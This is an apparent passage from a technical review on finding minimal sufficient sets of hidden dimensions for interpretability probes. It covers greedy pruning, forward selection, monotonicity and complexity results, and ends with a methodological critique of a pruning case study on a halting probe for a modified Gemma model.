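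Some methods therefore look for more than one set. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal group of input features that keeps a model's score $f$ at or above a threshold $\tau$ when they replace all the other features with a mask, usually the average value. They then mask that group and search the remaining features for another, repeating this until the score with every found group masked falls below $\tau$. In one beer review that a network had scored highly for aroma, they found three separate groups of words, each sufficient on its own.

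Their groups never overlap, which keeps the list short but can leave out valid sets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a review in which "tastes" and "good" are sufficient together, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". Once the search has masked "tastes" as part of one pair, it can't find the other.

The same work warns that a sufficient set can be an artefact of removing features. Features that could produce the prediction on their own may not be the ones that produced it from the full input. In another of its examples, either of two occurrences of the word "amazing" is sufficient for the prediction, but the model does not use one of them when the whole text is present.

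The sets found by Carter and colleagues and the explanations found by Ignatiev and colleagues each apply to one input, so they can differ between inputs. A set of hidden dimensions for a probe usually has to work for a whole dataset, which makes the smallest such set much harder to find.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

For one input and a linear probe, the smallest sufficient set is easy to find because each dimension contributes a fixed amount to the sum. As Carter and colleagues point out, the smallest set that keeps the sum above a threshold consists of the dimensions with the largest contributions.

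With several inputs, a dimension can be essential for one input and useless for another. For example, suppose a probe computes $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 0.5$ and predicts "+" when the result is above zero. Ablated dimensions are set to zero, and every prediction must stay right.

| Input | Label | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | + | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | + | 1 | 1 | 0 |
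| D | + | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | + | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "+" input is still classified correctly as long as it has a 1 in at least one of the remaining dimensions. Input A needs dimension 2 and input F needs dimension 3. Inputs B to E each have a 1 in at least one of those two dimensions, so $\{2, 3\}$ is the minimum sufficient set.

Choosing the fewest dimensions that cover every input is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard. Any set cover problem can be written as a table like this one, so a fast method for finding the minimum set of every linear probe would also solve every set cover problem. The difficulty therefore arises even in a probe that only adds up zeros and ones, without the complexity of a neural network.

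The earlier problem of finding the most informative $k$ dimensions for a probe is also NP-hard. Finding the smallest of Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder, because checking a single candidate means showing that the prediction holds for every possible value of the other features.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies such questions for circuits inside networks. Earlier, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reported proofs that finding circuits stays hard even when many practical obstacles are absent, and that no efficient method can approximate the answer in general.

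These are worst-case results, so finding the minimum set for a particular network may still be feasible. But they explain why most researchers settle for a set that they can't shrink by simple steps.

### Backward pruning

Greedy pruning starts with all the dimensions and tries to remove them one at a time:

```
S = all dimensions
for each dimension i, in a fixed order:
    if S without i is sufficient:
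        remove i from S
return S
```

Hadad and colleagues use this procedure for circuits, and Ignatiev and colleagues use essentially the same one to find their explanations. The test checks the current set against the criterion, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed over many removals.

The order can change the result. Suppose three dimensions contribute 4, 2 and 2 to a sum, and the criterion is a sum of at least 4.

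| Order | Sum after each attempted removal | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first: 2, 2, 4 | 6 (remove), 4 (remove), 0 (keep) | $\{4\}$ |
| Largest first: 4, 2, 2 | 4 (remove), 2 (keep), 2 (keep) | $\{2, 2\}$ |

Both results are subset-minimal, but only $\{4\}$ is a minimum set.

Instead of fixing the order in advance, researchers can test every remaining dimension at each step and remove the one that matters least at that point:

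```
S = all dimensions
repeat:
    for each dimension i in S:
        measure performance with only S without i
    j = the dimension whose removal leaves the best performance
    if S without j is not sufficient:
        return S
    remove j from S
```

This version responds to changes in importance during the search, such as when one of two duplicates becomes necessary because the other is gone.

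The extra tests add up. The first step takes $n$ tests, the next takes $n-1$, and so on, for a total of

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

if the search removes nearly everything.

| Search | Tests for $n$ dimensions | Tests for 5,376 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search along a fixed order | About $\log_2 n$ | 13 |
| One pass in a fixed order | $n$ | 5,376 |
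| New scores after every removal | About $n^2/2$ | 14.5 million |
| Every possible set | $2^n$ | About $10^{1618}$ |

The binary search looks for a point in the order where removing every dimension before it is acceptable but also removing the next one is not. This guarantees only that at least one dimension in the resulting set is necessary to it. Hadad and colleagues call such a set *quasi-minimal*, a notion they take from Adolfi and colleagues.

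An ordinary computer can run 14.5 million tests of a linear probe, even on a thousand inputs, because each removal only subtracts one term from each input's sum. The same search is usually impractical when the readout is the rest of a large language model.

Removing several dimensions per step is a common compromise. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) does this for photographs, using gradients to choose $k$ pixels at a time. A search over $p$ pixels then takes about $p/k$ gradient calculations, whereas the original method needs a number of model runs proportional to $p^2$. The resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

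### When adding a dimension can never hurt

One pass in any order gives a subset-minimal set if the criterion is *monotonic*, which means that adding dimensions to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient:

$$\text{if } S \subseteq T \text{ and } \Phi(S) \text{ is true, then } \Phi(T) \text{ is true.}$$

It follows that every subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient. The proof then takes three steps:

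1. Let $S$ be the result of the pass and $i$ any dimension in it. When the search tested $i$, the current set $C$ contained all of $S$, and $C$ without $i$ was insufficient.
2. $S$ without $i$ is a subset of $C$ without $i$, so it is insufficient too.
3. Every proper subset of $S$ lacks at least one of its dimensions, so it is a subset of $S$ without that dimension and is therefore insufficient.

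A failed test thus never needs repeating, and a second pass would remove nothing.

Greedy search can return any subset-minimal set, depending on the order in which it tests the dimensions. It reaches a given set $M$ if it tests all the dimensions outside $M$ first. Each of those removals succeeds because the remaining dimensions still include $M$, and no later removal can succeed because $M$ is subset-minimal. Some order therefore leads to the minimum set, but the search provides no way to identify that order.

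A bad removal order can leave a set much larger than necessary. If one dimension contributes 100, a hundred others contribute 1 each, and the criterion is a sum of at least 100, trying to remove the largest first leaves a set of 100 dimensions, although the minimum set has one. A subset-minimal set is therefore not guaranteed to be close to the smallest possible size.

A monotonic criterion also makes it possible to prove that a sufficient set is the smallest possible. A set of dimensions is a *blocking set* if removing it from the full set leaves an insufficient set. Every sufficient set must contain at least one dimension from every blocking set, because otherwise it would be a subset of an insufficient set, which monotonicity rules out.

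In the example with contributions 4, 2 and 2, the two smallest blocking sets each consist of the 4 and one of the 2s. The smallest set that contains a member of each, called a minimum hitting set, is $\{4\}$, which is also the minimum set.

Ignatiev and colleagues use this idea to find the smallest explanation. They choose the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every blocking set found so far, then test it. If the test fails, they get a new blocking set from it and repeat the search. The first set that passes must be a minimum set, since any smaller set would miss a known blocking set. In the worst case, the number of tests grows exponentially.

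Hadad and colleagues instead listed blocking sets of up to three parts in their image classifiers. The smallest set that contains at least one part from each blocking set gives a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. In some runs, greedy pruning reached this bound, which proves that it had found a minimum set. This method took the longest of those they compared, while binary search was the fastest and left the largest sets.

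### Making a criterion monotonic

Ordinary ablation criteria are often not monotonic. In the first example of a three-input probe, accuracy was 0.75 with only dimension 3 present, but fell to 0.50 with dimensions 1 and 3 present.

Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations avoid the problem because they don't depend on a single replacement value. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines these *abductive explanations* as minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the same prediction whatever values the other features take within stated bounds. Fixing another feature at its actual value only removes cases to check, so it can't break the guarantee. One greedy pass is therefore always enough to find a subset-minimal set.

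The stricter criterion can require more dimensions. Suppose that four dimensions contribute 4, 2, 2 and −3, and the sum must be at least 4. If removed dimensions are set to zero, $\{4\}$ is sufficient. But if each removed dimension can contribute anything between zero and its original value, the sum could be as low as $4 - 3 = 1$. The smallest set that guarantees a sum of at least 4 is $\{4, 2, 2\}$, for which the sum can't fall below 5.

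Hadad and colleagues extend this approach to components inside a network. They require the outputs to stay close for a whole region of inputs and for all values the removed components could take in a region at least as large. They prove that the criterion is monotonic if any mixture of the components' possible values is itself possible. This condition is demanding, since values in a real hidden state are usually correlated. The checks also need a verifier, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

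### When adding a dimension can hurt

Without monotonicity, a removal that fails early in the pass may succeed later. In the earlier example, the contributions are 4, 2, 2 and −3. Zeros replace the removed contributions, and the sum must be at least 4. The full sum is 5, and the search tests the dimensions in the order 2, 2, 4, −3.

| Pass | Attempted removal | Sum without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
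| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | −3 | 8 | Remove |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Remove |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Remove |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Keep |

One pass keeps three dimensions, although one is sufficient. The 2s are needed to offset the −3 while it is present, and the search doesn't go back to them after removing it. A second pass removes both 2s.

Repeating the pass until no single dimension can be removed always gives a locally minimal set. This takes at most about $n^2/2$ tests, because every pass except the last removes at least one dimension. But a locally minimal set can still be larger than necessary. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3 and −3, and the sum must stay between 4 and 6. Removing any one of them moves the sum outside this range, but the 5 alone is sufficient. A two-sided limit like this makes sense when researchers want to keep a readout's output close to its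 original value, here 5, instead of only preserving its predicted label.

| Removed | Sum | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| −3 | 8 | No |
| 3 and −3 | 5 | Yes |

Removing any one dimension fails the test, so the search keeps all three no matter how many times it repeats. Removing 3 and −3 together leaves the sum unchanged. Testing all pairs would find this pair, but a set of 5,376 dimensions has about 14.4 million pairs, and larger groups can also cancel.

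Carter and colleagues deal with this by continuing to remove features even after the score falls below the threshold. At each step, their search drops the feature whose removal lowers the score least, until none are left. It then adds the features back in reverse order and stops at the first sufficient set.

A similar search solves the last example if it ranks removals by how close the sum stays to 5. Removing the 3 or the −3 moves the sum 3 away from 5, while removing the 5 moves it 5 away. The search therefore removes either the 3 or the −3, which leaves an insufficient set, and then removes the other. On the way back, it finds that $\{5\}$ is sufficient.

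The search returns the smallest sufficient set it passed through. This set is locally minimal, because even the least harmful next removal made it insufficient. But it may not be subset-minimal, because the search follows only one path through the possible sets.

### Forward selection

Forward selection, the kind of greedy search that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used, works in the opposite direction:

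```
S = empty set
while S is not sufficient:
    for each dimension i not in S:
        measure performance with only S and i
    add the dimension that gives the best performance
return S
```

Greedy forward selection takes fewer tests than backward pruning that rescores the remaining dimensions after each removal, if the final set is small. Choosing 100 of 5,376 dimensions takes about 533,000 tests, compared with more than 14 million to prune down to 100.

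With the contributions 5, 3 and −3, forward selection picks the 5 first and stops. But it can pick a dimension early that later becomes redundant. In the set cover example, dimension 1 covers four of the "+" inputs, while dimensions 2 and 3 cover three each. Forward selection therefore starts with dimension 1, then adds dimension 2 to cover input A and dimension 3 to cover input F. It ends with all three, although $\{2, 3\}$ is sufficient. A backward pass over the result would remove dimension 1.

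Researchers disagree about which direction is better. Carter and colleagues prefer backward selection because it tests each feature alongside all the others that remain, so it can account for interactions. Forward selection can miss features that matter only together, such as the two inputs of an AND. Wolfe, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose forward selection in *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* because earlier work on making networks smaller had found that it performed better than backward elimination. These preferences don't necessarily conflict, because forward selection has many good first choices in a network with many interchangeable neurons but may have none when a prediction depends on a specific combination of features.

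The best-known guarantee for forward selection requires performance to be *submodular*, meaning that a dimension adds less the more dimensions are already present. Wolfe and colleagues mention submodular methods as another way to analyse greedy selection, citing Nemhauser and colleagues (1978). Let $F(S)$ be a submodular performance measure that never falls when a dimension is added and is zero for the empty set. Let $F^*$ be its highest value over all sets of $k$ dimensions.

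Adding all $k$ dimensions of that best set to the current set $S$ would raise performance to at least $F^*$. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least $F^* - F(S)$, so at least one of them gains $1/k$ of this gap or more. Forward selection picks the largest gain available, so each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps,

$$F(S_k) \ \ge\ \left(1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right)F^* \ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)F^* \ \approx\ 0.63\,F^*$$

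In the set cover example, the number of inputs covered meets these conditions. Two steps of forward selection cover five of the six "+" inputs, well above the guaranteed 63%.

Trained networks generally don't meet these conditions. Even an AND function violates submodularity, because its second input adds nothing alone but raises the output from 0 to 1 once the first is present. Carter and colleagues consider such assumptions inappropriate for trained models in general.

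Wolfe and colleagues prove a different guarantee that doesn't require submodularity. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the contributions of $N$ neurons. At each step, they add the neuron that gives the lowest squared error on the training data when the output is the average over the neurons selected so far. After $k$ steps, the loss $\ell_k$ satisfies

$$\ell_k \ \le\ \frac{\ell_1}{k} + \frac{D^2}{2k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathcal L_N$$

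where $\mathcal L_N$ is the loss of the full network and $D$ is the largest distance between the outputs of any two neurons over the dataset. The first two terms shrink in proportion to $1/k$, so the bound approaches the loss of the full network. With $\ell_1 = 0.5$, $D^2 = 1$ and $\mathcal L_N = 0.01$, for example, the loss is at most 0.109 after 10 steps and 0.020 after 100.

This bound is stronger than any available for backward pruning without monotonicity, but it doesn't carry over directly to a frozen readout. Dividing by the number of selected neurons instead of by $N$ gives each of them a larger weight than it had in the full network, and the search may increase a neuron's weight further by selecting it several times. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a form of training. The bound also covers only the training loss and doesn't guarantee that the selected set is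 minimal.

### Greedy and magnitude pruning on modular addition

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared greedy pruning with *magnitude pruning*, which removes the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. The networks were trained on 60% of all pairs of numbers and tested on the rest.

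The greedy search repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal raised the training error least, recalculating every neuron's effect each time. It removed a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, without retraining the network. Sager and colleagues recorded how many neurons were left just before test accuracy first fell below 95%.

They did this for networks trained in different ways. In "equalised" training, they rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron in the layer, which spreads the computation over more neurons. In "gain" training, they gave each neuron's input an adjustable multiplier that training pushed towards zero, which concentrates the computation in fewer neurons. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the range in brackets.

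| Training | Neurons in the layer | Left by greedy pruning | Left by magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 70 (63–81) | 88 |
| Equalised | 256 | 155 (100–230) | 215 |
| Gain | 256 | 24 (22–25) | 25 |
| Standard | 2,048 | 73 (33–98) | 143 |
| Equalised | 2,048 | 171 (138–229) | 1,692 |
| Gain | 2,048 | 18 (14–22) | 18 |

The two methods agree when most neurons have tiny weights and are clearly unused, as with gain training. They differ most in the wide equalised network, where magnitude pruning kept about ten times as many neurons. That network's outgoing weights are all nearly the same size, so their sizes are little help in identifying which neurons it needs.

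The greedy sets are sufficient by construction, but they may not even be locally minimal. The search used training error to choose each removal but test accuracy to decide whether the set was still sufficient, so when it stopped, a different removal might still have kept test accuracy above 95%.

Stopping at the first failure made little difference in these networks, though. When Sager and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set anywhere along the path that was still at least 95% accurate, the averages for the wide networks changed from 73, 171 and 18 to 71, 162 and 17. The search could still have missed cancelling groups like the 3 and −3, because it followed the same path in both cases.

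The size of the sets depends heavily on the stopping criterion. In the equalised network with 256 neurons, lowering the required accuracy from 95% to 90% reduced the average set from 155 neurons to 96. This network is only about 97.6% accurate before pruning, so it can lose less accuracy than the standard one before reaching a fixed threshold. To correct for this difference, Sager and colleagues also ran the search with a threshold two percentage points below each network's starting accuracy. The wide equalised network still needed 2.6 times as many neurons as the wide standard one.

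All these networks add numbers in essentially the same way, by representing them as angles on a circle. The size of a sufficient set therefore can't depend only on the task or the method of calculation. If 18 neurons are sufficient in one network, another network that performs the same calculation may still need ten times as many.

A set can also preserve accuracy without preserving the network's calculation. Sager and colleagues measured how closely the networks' outputs matched the trigonometric formula for adding angles. In the simple networks, pruning reduced this fit by at most 0.11, for example from 0.90 to 0.81. In a small transformer, it fell from 0.99 to 0.44, though the pruned network still met the 95% criterion.

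### Comparison with random sets of the same size

A small sufficient set is less impressive if a random set of the same size works as well. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a selection method that uses neither labels nor gradients.

Their method reduces each hidden neuron to a plus or minus sign and counts how often each pattern of signs occurs in the data. If only some neurons remain, several patterns become indistinguishable. The method then pretends that all the patterns in such a group are equally common, and measures how far this is from their true frequencies:

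$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the true frequency of the pattern $\phi$ and $\bar p(\phi)$ is its frequency under this assumption. The result is called the *mapping entropy*, and the best set of a given size is the one with the lowest mapping entropy. Mele and colleagues checked every set in a network with 10 hidden neurons. For networks with 25 or 30, they used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck the way a greedy search can.

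They tested the method on networks with 30 hidden neurons. One network distinguished two kinds of artificial pattern, and the other the handwritten digits 1 and 7 at varying positions in the image. On the artificial patterns, the selected sets of 8 or 12 neurons were more accurate than typical random sets. The advantage was smaller at 15 and 18 neurons and gone at 22. On the digits, the advantage was clearest between 3 and 12 neurons. When most of the layer remains, nearly any choice of neurons works, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a method has found the important ones.

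The network for the artificial patterns also has, loosely speaking, two very different sufficient sets. Half of its neurons respond to a small part of the input and the other half to patterns that extend across it, and either half alone can separate the two classes. Late in training, the method chose almost only neurons of the first kind for very small sets and almost only neurons of the second kind for sets of about 10 or more. A single greedy run that ended in one half would not show that the other half can also separate the classes.

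However, these sets are not sufficient for a frozen readout. Mele and colleagues adjusted the network's output threshold after pruning it for the artificial patterns. Without this step, accuracy would have been close to 50% for every reduced set, because removing neurons shifts the outputs for both classes in the same direction. They compared their method only with random selection, so the results don't show whether it would do better than greedy pruning or a ranking by weights or gradients.

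## A worked case: from 5,376 dimensions to 107

Aviss's search ranks dimensions by summed weight products and makes one greedy pass, using zero ablation and keeping the probe frozen. The probe is meant to determine how much computation a language model should use for each token.

### What the probe predicts

The State Stream Transformer is a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that can make one to four passes over each token. Aviss tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With one pass per token, the model got 101 right. Rerunning only the failures with two, three and then four passes added 11, 2 and 7 correct answers, for a total of 121. This procedure requires knowing which answers are wrong. Giving every question more passes doesn't work, because the extra computation also turns right answers into wrong ones. In a separate set of runs, going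 from one pass to four lost 36 of the 109 right answers and fixed only 12 of the 89 wrong ones.

The probe is therefore trained to predict whether one more pass would break a correct answer. After each pass, it reads the hidden state of layer 15 at the first generated token. The label is "must halt" if the model has already solved the question at this depth or a shallower one but fails it with one more pass. Every other case is "safe", including wrong answers that further passes might fix. When the probe gives "must halt" a probability above 30%, the model keeps its current number of passes for the rest of the question.

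The training data come from the 121 questions that the model can solve at some depth. A response can take several turns, and each turn supplies one hidden state per depth, up to the depth that solved the question. This gives 357 hidden states, which Aviss calls timesteps. Of these, 68 (from 48 questions) are "must halt" and 289 are "safe".

Aviss first trained a two-layer probe with 64 internal neurons and 344,193 parameters, then one with 10 neurons and 53,781 parameters. Both used the same random seed and no penalty on the weights. The model gets 117 questions right when either probe sets the depth, 16 more than with a single pass.

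The probe can make two kinds of costly error. In an *overthink*, it lets the model continue and lose a correct answer. In a *miss*, it stops the model at a wrong answer that more passes would have corrected. The other 77 questions are wrong at every depth, so in all of the ablation tables

$$\text{correct} = 121 - \text{overthinks} - \text{misses}$$

Both probes have no overthinks and four misses.

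### Ablating the probe's own neurons

Before turning to the inputs, Aviss ablated the probe's 64 neurons. Aviss ranked them by their mean absolute contribution to the output. The top ten accounted for 93% of the total, and neuron 44 alone for 20.4%.

| Neurons | Correct | Overthinks | Misses | "Must halt" states detected | "Safe" states left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 117 | 0 | 4 | 68 of 68 | 257 of 289 |
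| Top 10 only | 117 | 0 | 4 | 68 of 68 | 250 of 289 |
| Neuron 44 removed | 102 | 0 | 19 | 68 of 68 | 10 of 289 |
| Other nine of the top 10 removed | 90 | 31 | 0 | 0 of 68 | 289 of 289 |

Ten neurons reproduce the full result, which is why Aviss trained the smaller probe. Without neuron 44, the probe halts almost everywhere and scores 102, only one better than halting after the first pass on every question. It never halts if neuron 44 is kept and the other nine are removed.

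Removing neuron 44 hardly changes how the probe weights its inputs, since the overall weight vectors with and without it have a correlation of 0.9954. Aviss describes the neuron as a counterbalancing offset. Zeroing it raises the output for nearly every input, much like a change of threshold, so the 102 is weak evidence that neuron 44 holds information the other neurons lack. Replacing the neuron's output with its average, or choosing a new threshold, might restore most of the 117.

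### Keeping the top K dimensions

The input search was meant to find which of the 5,376 hidden dimensions the probe needs. Aviss appears to have run it on the 64-neuron probe, since the description refers to "10 of the 64 probe neurons". Aviss ranked the dimensions by summed weight products, kept the top $K$ and set the rest to zero. A set passed only if it reproduced the original result exactly: 117 correct, no overthinks and four misses.

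| K | Correct | Overthinks | Misses | Same as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 750 | 115 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 761 | 117 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 775 | 117 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 117 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 1,500 | 99 | 22 | 0 | No |
| 5,376 | 117 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

Keeping the top 1,500 dimensions instead of the top 1,000 reduces the number of correct answers by 18, and the model does worse than with no probe. Aviss explains that the dimensions ranked from 1,000 to 1,500 shift the output, and that lower-ranked dimensions normally compensate for this shift. The errors fit that explanation, since 22 overthinks and no misses mean that the probe now halts too rarely.

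Zeroing dimensions that have nonzero averages shifts the threshold, which may account for part of the fall at 1,500. Repeating the sweep with each removed dimension set to its mean instead would show how much, but Aviss reports results only for zeroing.

The table also undermines the claim that 761 is the smallest $K$ that works. Aviss found it by binary search between 750 and 775, which is reliable only if the result changes only once, from failure to success, as $K$ increases. Here the result is failure again by 1,000 and success again by 5,376. The table has no values between 500 and 750, and one of those might also pass.

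The results with 500 and 761 dimensions differ by only two questions. A criterion that tolerated two errors would have let the search start from 500 dimensions or fewer, and probably end with a smaller set. Sager and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to the criterion when they relaxed their accuracy threshold.

### The greedy pass

Aviss then made a greedy pass over the 761 dimensions, starting with the lowest-ranked, and called a dimension "essential" if zeroing it changed the error counts. The pass removed 654 dimensions and left 107, or 2.0% of the hidden state. A final check confirmed that these 107 together give 117 correct answers, no overthinks and four misses.

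The 107 remaining dimensions are spread across the hidden state, from dimension 9 to dimension 5,364. Their median rank by weight is 166. Only 43 come from the top 100, so the search removed the other 57. Another 21 come from ranks 500 to 761.

At least one of those low-ranked dimensions was kept because of where the greedy pass started. The binary search put the boundary at 761, so the top 760 must have failed. The greedy pass began by removing the dimension ranked 761st, which left exactly those 760, so it had to mark that dimension as essential. Had it started from the top 775, which also pass, it would have tested other dimensions first and might have been able to remove this one.

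### Sufficient, but not shown to be essential

The 107 dimensions are sufficient for this frozen probe on these questions when the other dimensions are set to zero and the original error counts are the criterion. Aviss also writes that zeroing any one of the 107 degrades the probe's accuracy, but the search doesn't establish this.

The greedy pass labeled a dimension "essential" after testing it once, while many other dimensions were still present. The sweep shows that the criterion isn't monotonic, so one pass doesn't prove that the 107 are subset-minimal, or even that no single dimension can be removed. According to Aviss, a dimension becomes critical because of the cumulative loss from earlier removals, which makes the result depend on the order of testing.

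A set can fail the test without lowering accuracy. The top 1,000 dimensions also give 117 correct answers, but they fail because they produce one fewer miss and one more overthink. A removal that corrected one of the four misses would also fail, even though it would raise the score to 118. The criterion compares only the number of errors of each type, so a set could pass with four different misses.

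The paper does not compare its 107 dimensions with random sets of the same size, with the top 107 by weight, or with sets found by removing dimensions in another order. The top 500 already give 115 correct answers, so it would be useful to know how far the top 107 fall short. Mele and colleagues could see where their selection method stopped having an advantage because they compared it with random sets.

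### A score on the training questions

Of the questions, 77 are wrong whatever the probe does, and all the others supplied its training data. The score of 117 is therefore a result on training data. A linear classifier with 5,376 inputs can fit any labels on almost any set of 357 points, so detecting all 68 "must halt" states is weak evidence on its own that the probe learned a general rule. Greedy pruning preserves whatever the probe does on these questions, including anything it has memorised.

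Aviss gives two size-based arguments against memorisation. The first uses Cover's theorem, which counts the ways a linear classifier can label a set of points. The small probe's output layer has ten inputs, so it can produce every possible labelling of at most 11 points, far fewer than the 48 "must halt" questions. Aviss acknowledges that this bound leaves out the first layer and replies that the whole probe is nearly linear. But a linear function of 5,376 inputs already has ample capacity to memorise.

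The same theorem casts doubt on the second argument, that 107 dimensions are too few for a lookup table covering 48 questions and 357 hidden states. With 107 inputs, a linear classifier can produce almost any labelling of 121 points, one for each question. Fitting all 357 states would be much harder, but the score doesn't require it, since the 64-neuron probe wrongly halts on 32 "safe" states and still gets 117.

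The labels are also noisy. They come from comparing the staged runs, in which only failures continued to the next depth, with separate runs that gave every question the same depth. The two sets of runs batched questions differently, which causes small numerical differences that can change the generated text. With a single pass in both, their results differed on 36 of the 198 questions, and 14 of the 101 questions that the staged run got right failed in the other run. If batching had a similar effect with more passes, some of the 48 "must halt" questions have that label for reasons unrelated to extra computation.

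### The held-out test

The better evidence against pure memorisation is a leave-one-out test. For each of the 48 "must halt" questions, Aviss removed all of that question's hidden states from the training data, trained a new probe and checked whether it handled the question correctly. The new probes succeeded on 29 of the 48, or 60%. The original probe detects all 48, so it fits its training questions much better than new ones.

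To decide whether 29 is more than luck, Aviss assumed that a probe which had only memorised its data would halt on a new question at its usual rate. The 10-neuron probe halts on 133 of the 357 states, or 37.3%. The probability of at least 29 successes is then

$$\sum_{k=29}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\,0.373^k\,0.627^{48-k} \approx 0.00094$$

This result depends heavily on the 37.3% rate, which comes from states the probe was trained on. Aviss held out only "must halt" questions, so the test doesn't measure how often a new probe halts on unseen "safe" ones. If the true rate for unseen states were 48%, the probability would be about 0.06. At layer 7, the probes got 33 of 45 held-out questions right, a higher share than at layer 15, but the result was not significant ($p = 0.114$) because the probe there halts so often. For the 64-neuron probe at layer 15, Aviss uses a rate of 42.1%, but the detection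 counts above give 100 of 357, or 28%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of layer weakens the test further. Aviss tried eight layers and reports held-out results for four. Aviss chose layer 15 partly because it passed this test, which the other three did not. The small probe's $p$-value comes from the same 48 questions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The binomial formula also treats the 48 results as independent, although any two of the probes share nearly all their training data. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* shows that such tests can understate or overstate significance. In one simulation with no real effect, a binomial test on cross-validated results gave no false positives in 1,000 datasets, when about 50 were expected. By contrast, counting repeated tests of the same data as separate trials greatly overstated significance.

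A permutation test avoids these assumptions. In *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia*, a study of brain recordings, the researchers shuffled the diagnostic labels 1,000 times and repeated the entire procedure each time, including the selection of features. The $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled runs that do at least as well}}{1 + 1000}$$

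The equivalent for the halting probe would be to swap labels between questions, then repeat the layer selection, training and held-out test.

A perfect leave-one-out result would support the probe but not the choice of 107 dimensions, because each new probe used all 5,376. Aviss also trained a linear classifier on just the 107, and it got 39 of the 48 held-out questions right, compared with 29 before. The comparison is unfair because the greedy pass had already used all 48 questions to choose the dimensions. A fair test would repeat the ranking and pruning for every held-out question, without that question's data. The reported $p$-value also implies that the linear classifier halts on roughly 53% of states, so some of the improvement may come from halting more often.

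### Runs that would test the word "essential"

In the strict sense, a dimension is essential if every sufficient set contains it. None of the runs below requires retraining the language model, and most need only the frozen probe.

| Run | Result that would count against "essential" |
|---|---|
| Zero one of the 107 and keep the other 5,375 dimensions | The error counts stay the same |
| Make a second greedy pass over the 107 | The pass removes some of them |
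| Prune in random orders, or start from 775 or all 5,376 dimensions | The final sets differ |
| Repeat the search with means in place of zeros | The final set is different or much smaller |
| Test the top 107 by weight and random sets of 107 | They score about as well |
| Prune the 10-neuron probe and probes trained with other seeds | Each probe needs different dimensions |

The first run is the simplest and could settle whether many of the 107 dimensions are essential. If the counts stay the same without a dimension, the other 5,375 are sufficient, so that dimension can't be essential. A change in the counts would be less conclusive, since a smaller set without that dimension might still pass. The last run distinguishes the dimensions one trained probe depends on from those any such probe would depend on. A new probe trained on the other 5,269 dimensions would show whether the same signal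 is available elsewhere in the hidden state.

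## When a readout depends on dimensions that carry only noise

A dimension can survive greedy pruning even if it holds no information about the label. The probe may use it to cancel noise in other dimensions, or its values may have matched the training labels by chance. "Noise absorption" describes both cases but is not an established technical term. The two cases need different checks because cancelling noise also helps on new data, while fitting chance patterns helps only on the training data.

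### Cancelling noise

Suppose the label $s$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and $n$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden state has two dimensions:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

$x_2$ is independent of the label, so no probe can beat chance with $x_2$ alone. But the probe $x_1 - x_2$ computes $s$ exactly and is always right.

| Inputs to the frozen probe | Result | Accuracy |
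|---|---|---|
| Both intact | $s$ | 100% |
| $x_2$ set to zero | $s + n$ | 84% |
| $x_2$ taken from another input | $s + n - n'$ | 76% |
| $x_1$ set to zero | $-n$ | 50% |

With $x_2$ at zero, the probe is wrong when the noise outweighs the label, which happens 16% of the time. The mean of $x_2$ is also zero, so mean ablation gives the same result, unlike in the earlier case of a constant offset. Resampling $x_2$ causes more errors because it adds a second source of noise.

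Refitting doesn't recover the loss, since the best probe on $x_1$ alone is also 84% accurate. The frozen and refitted drops are both 16 points. $x_2$ carried information about the noise that was found nowhere else. If a third dimension also equalled $n$, a new probe could use it instead, and the refitted drop would be zero.

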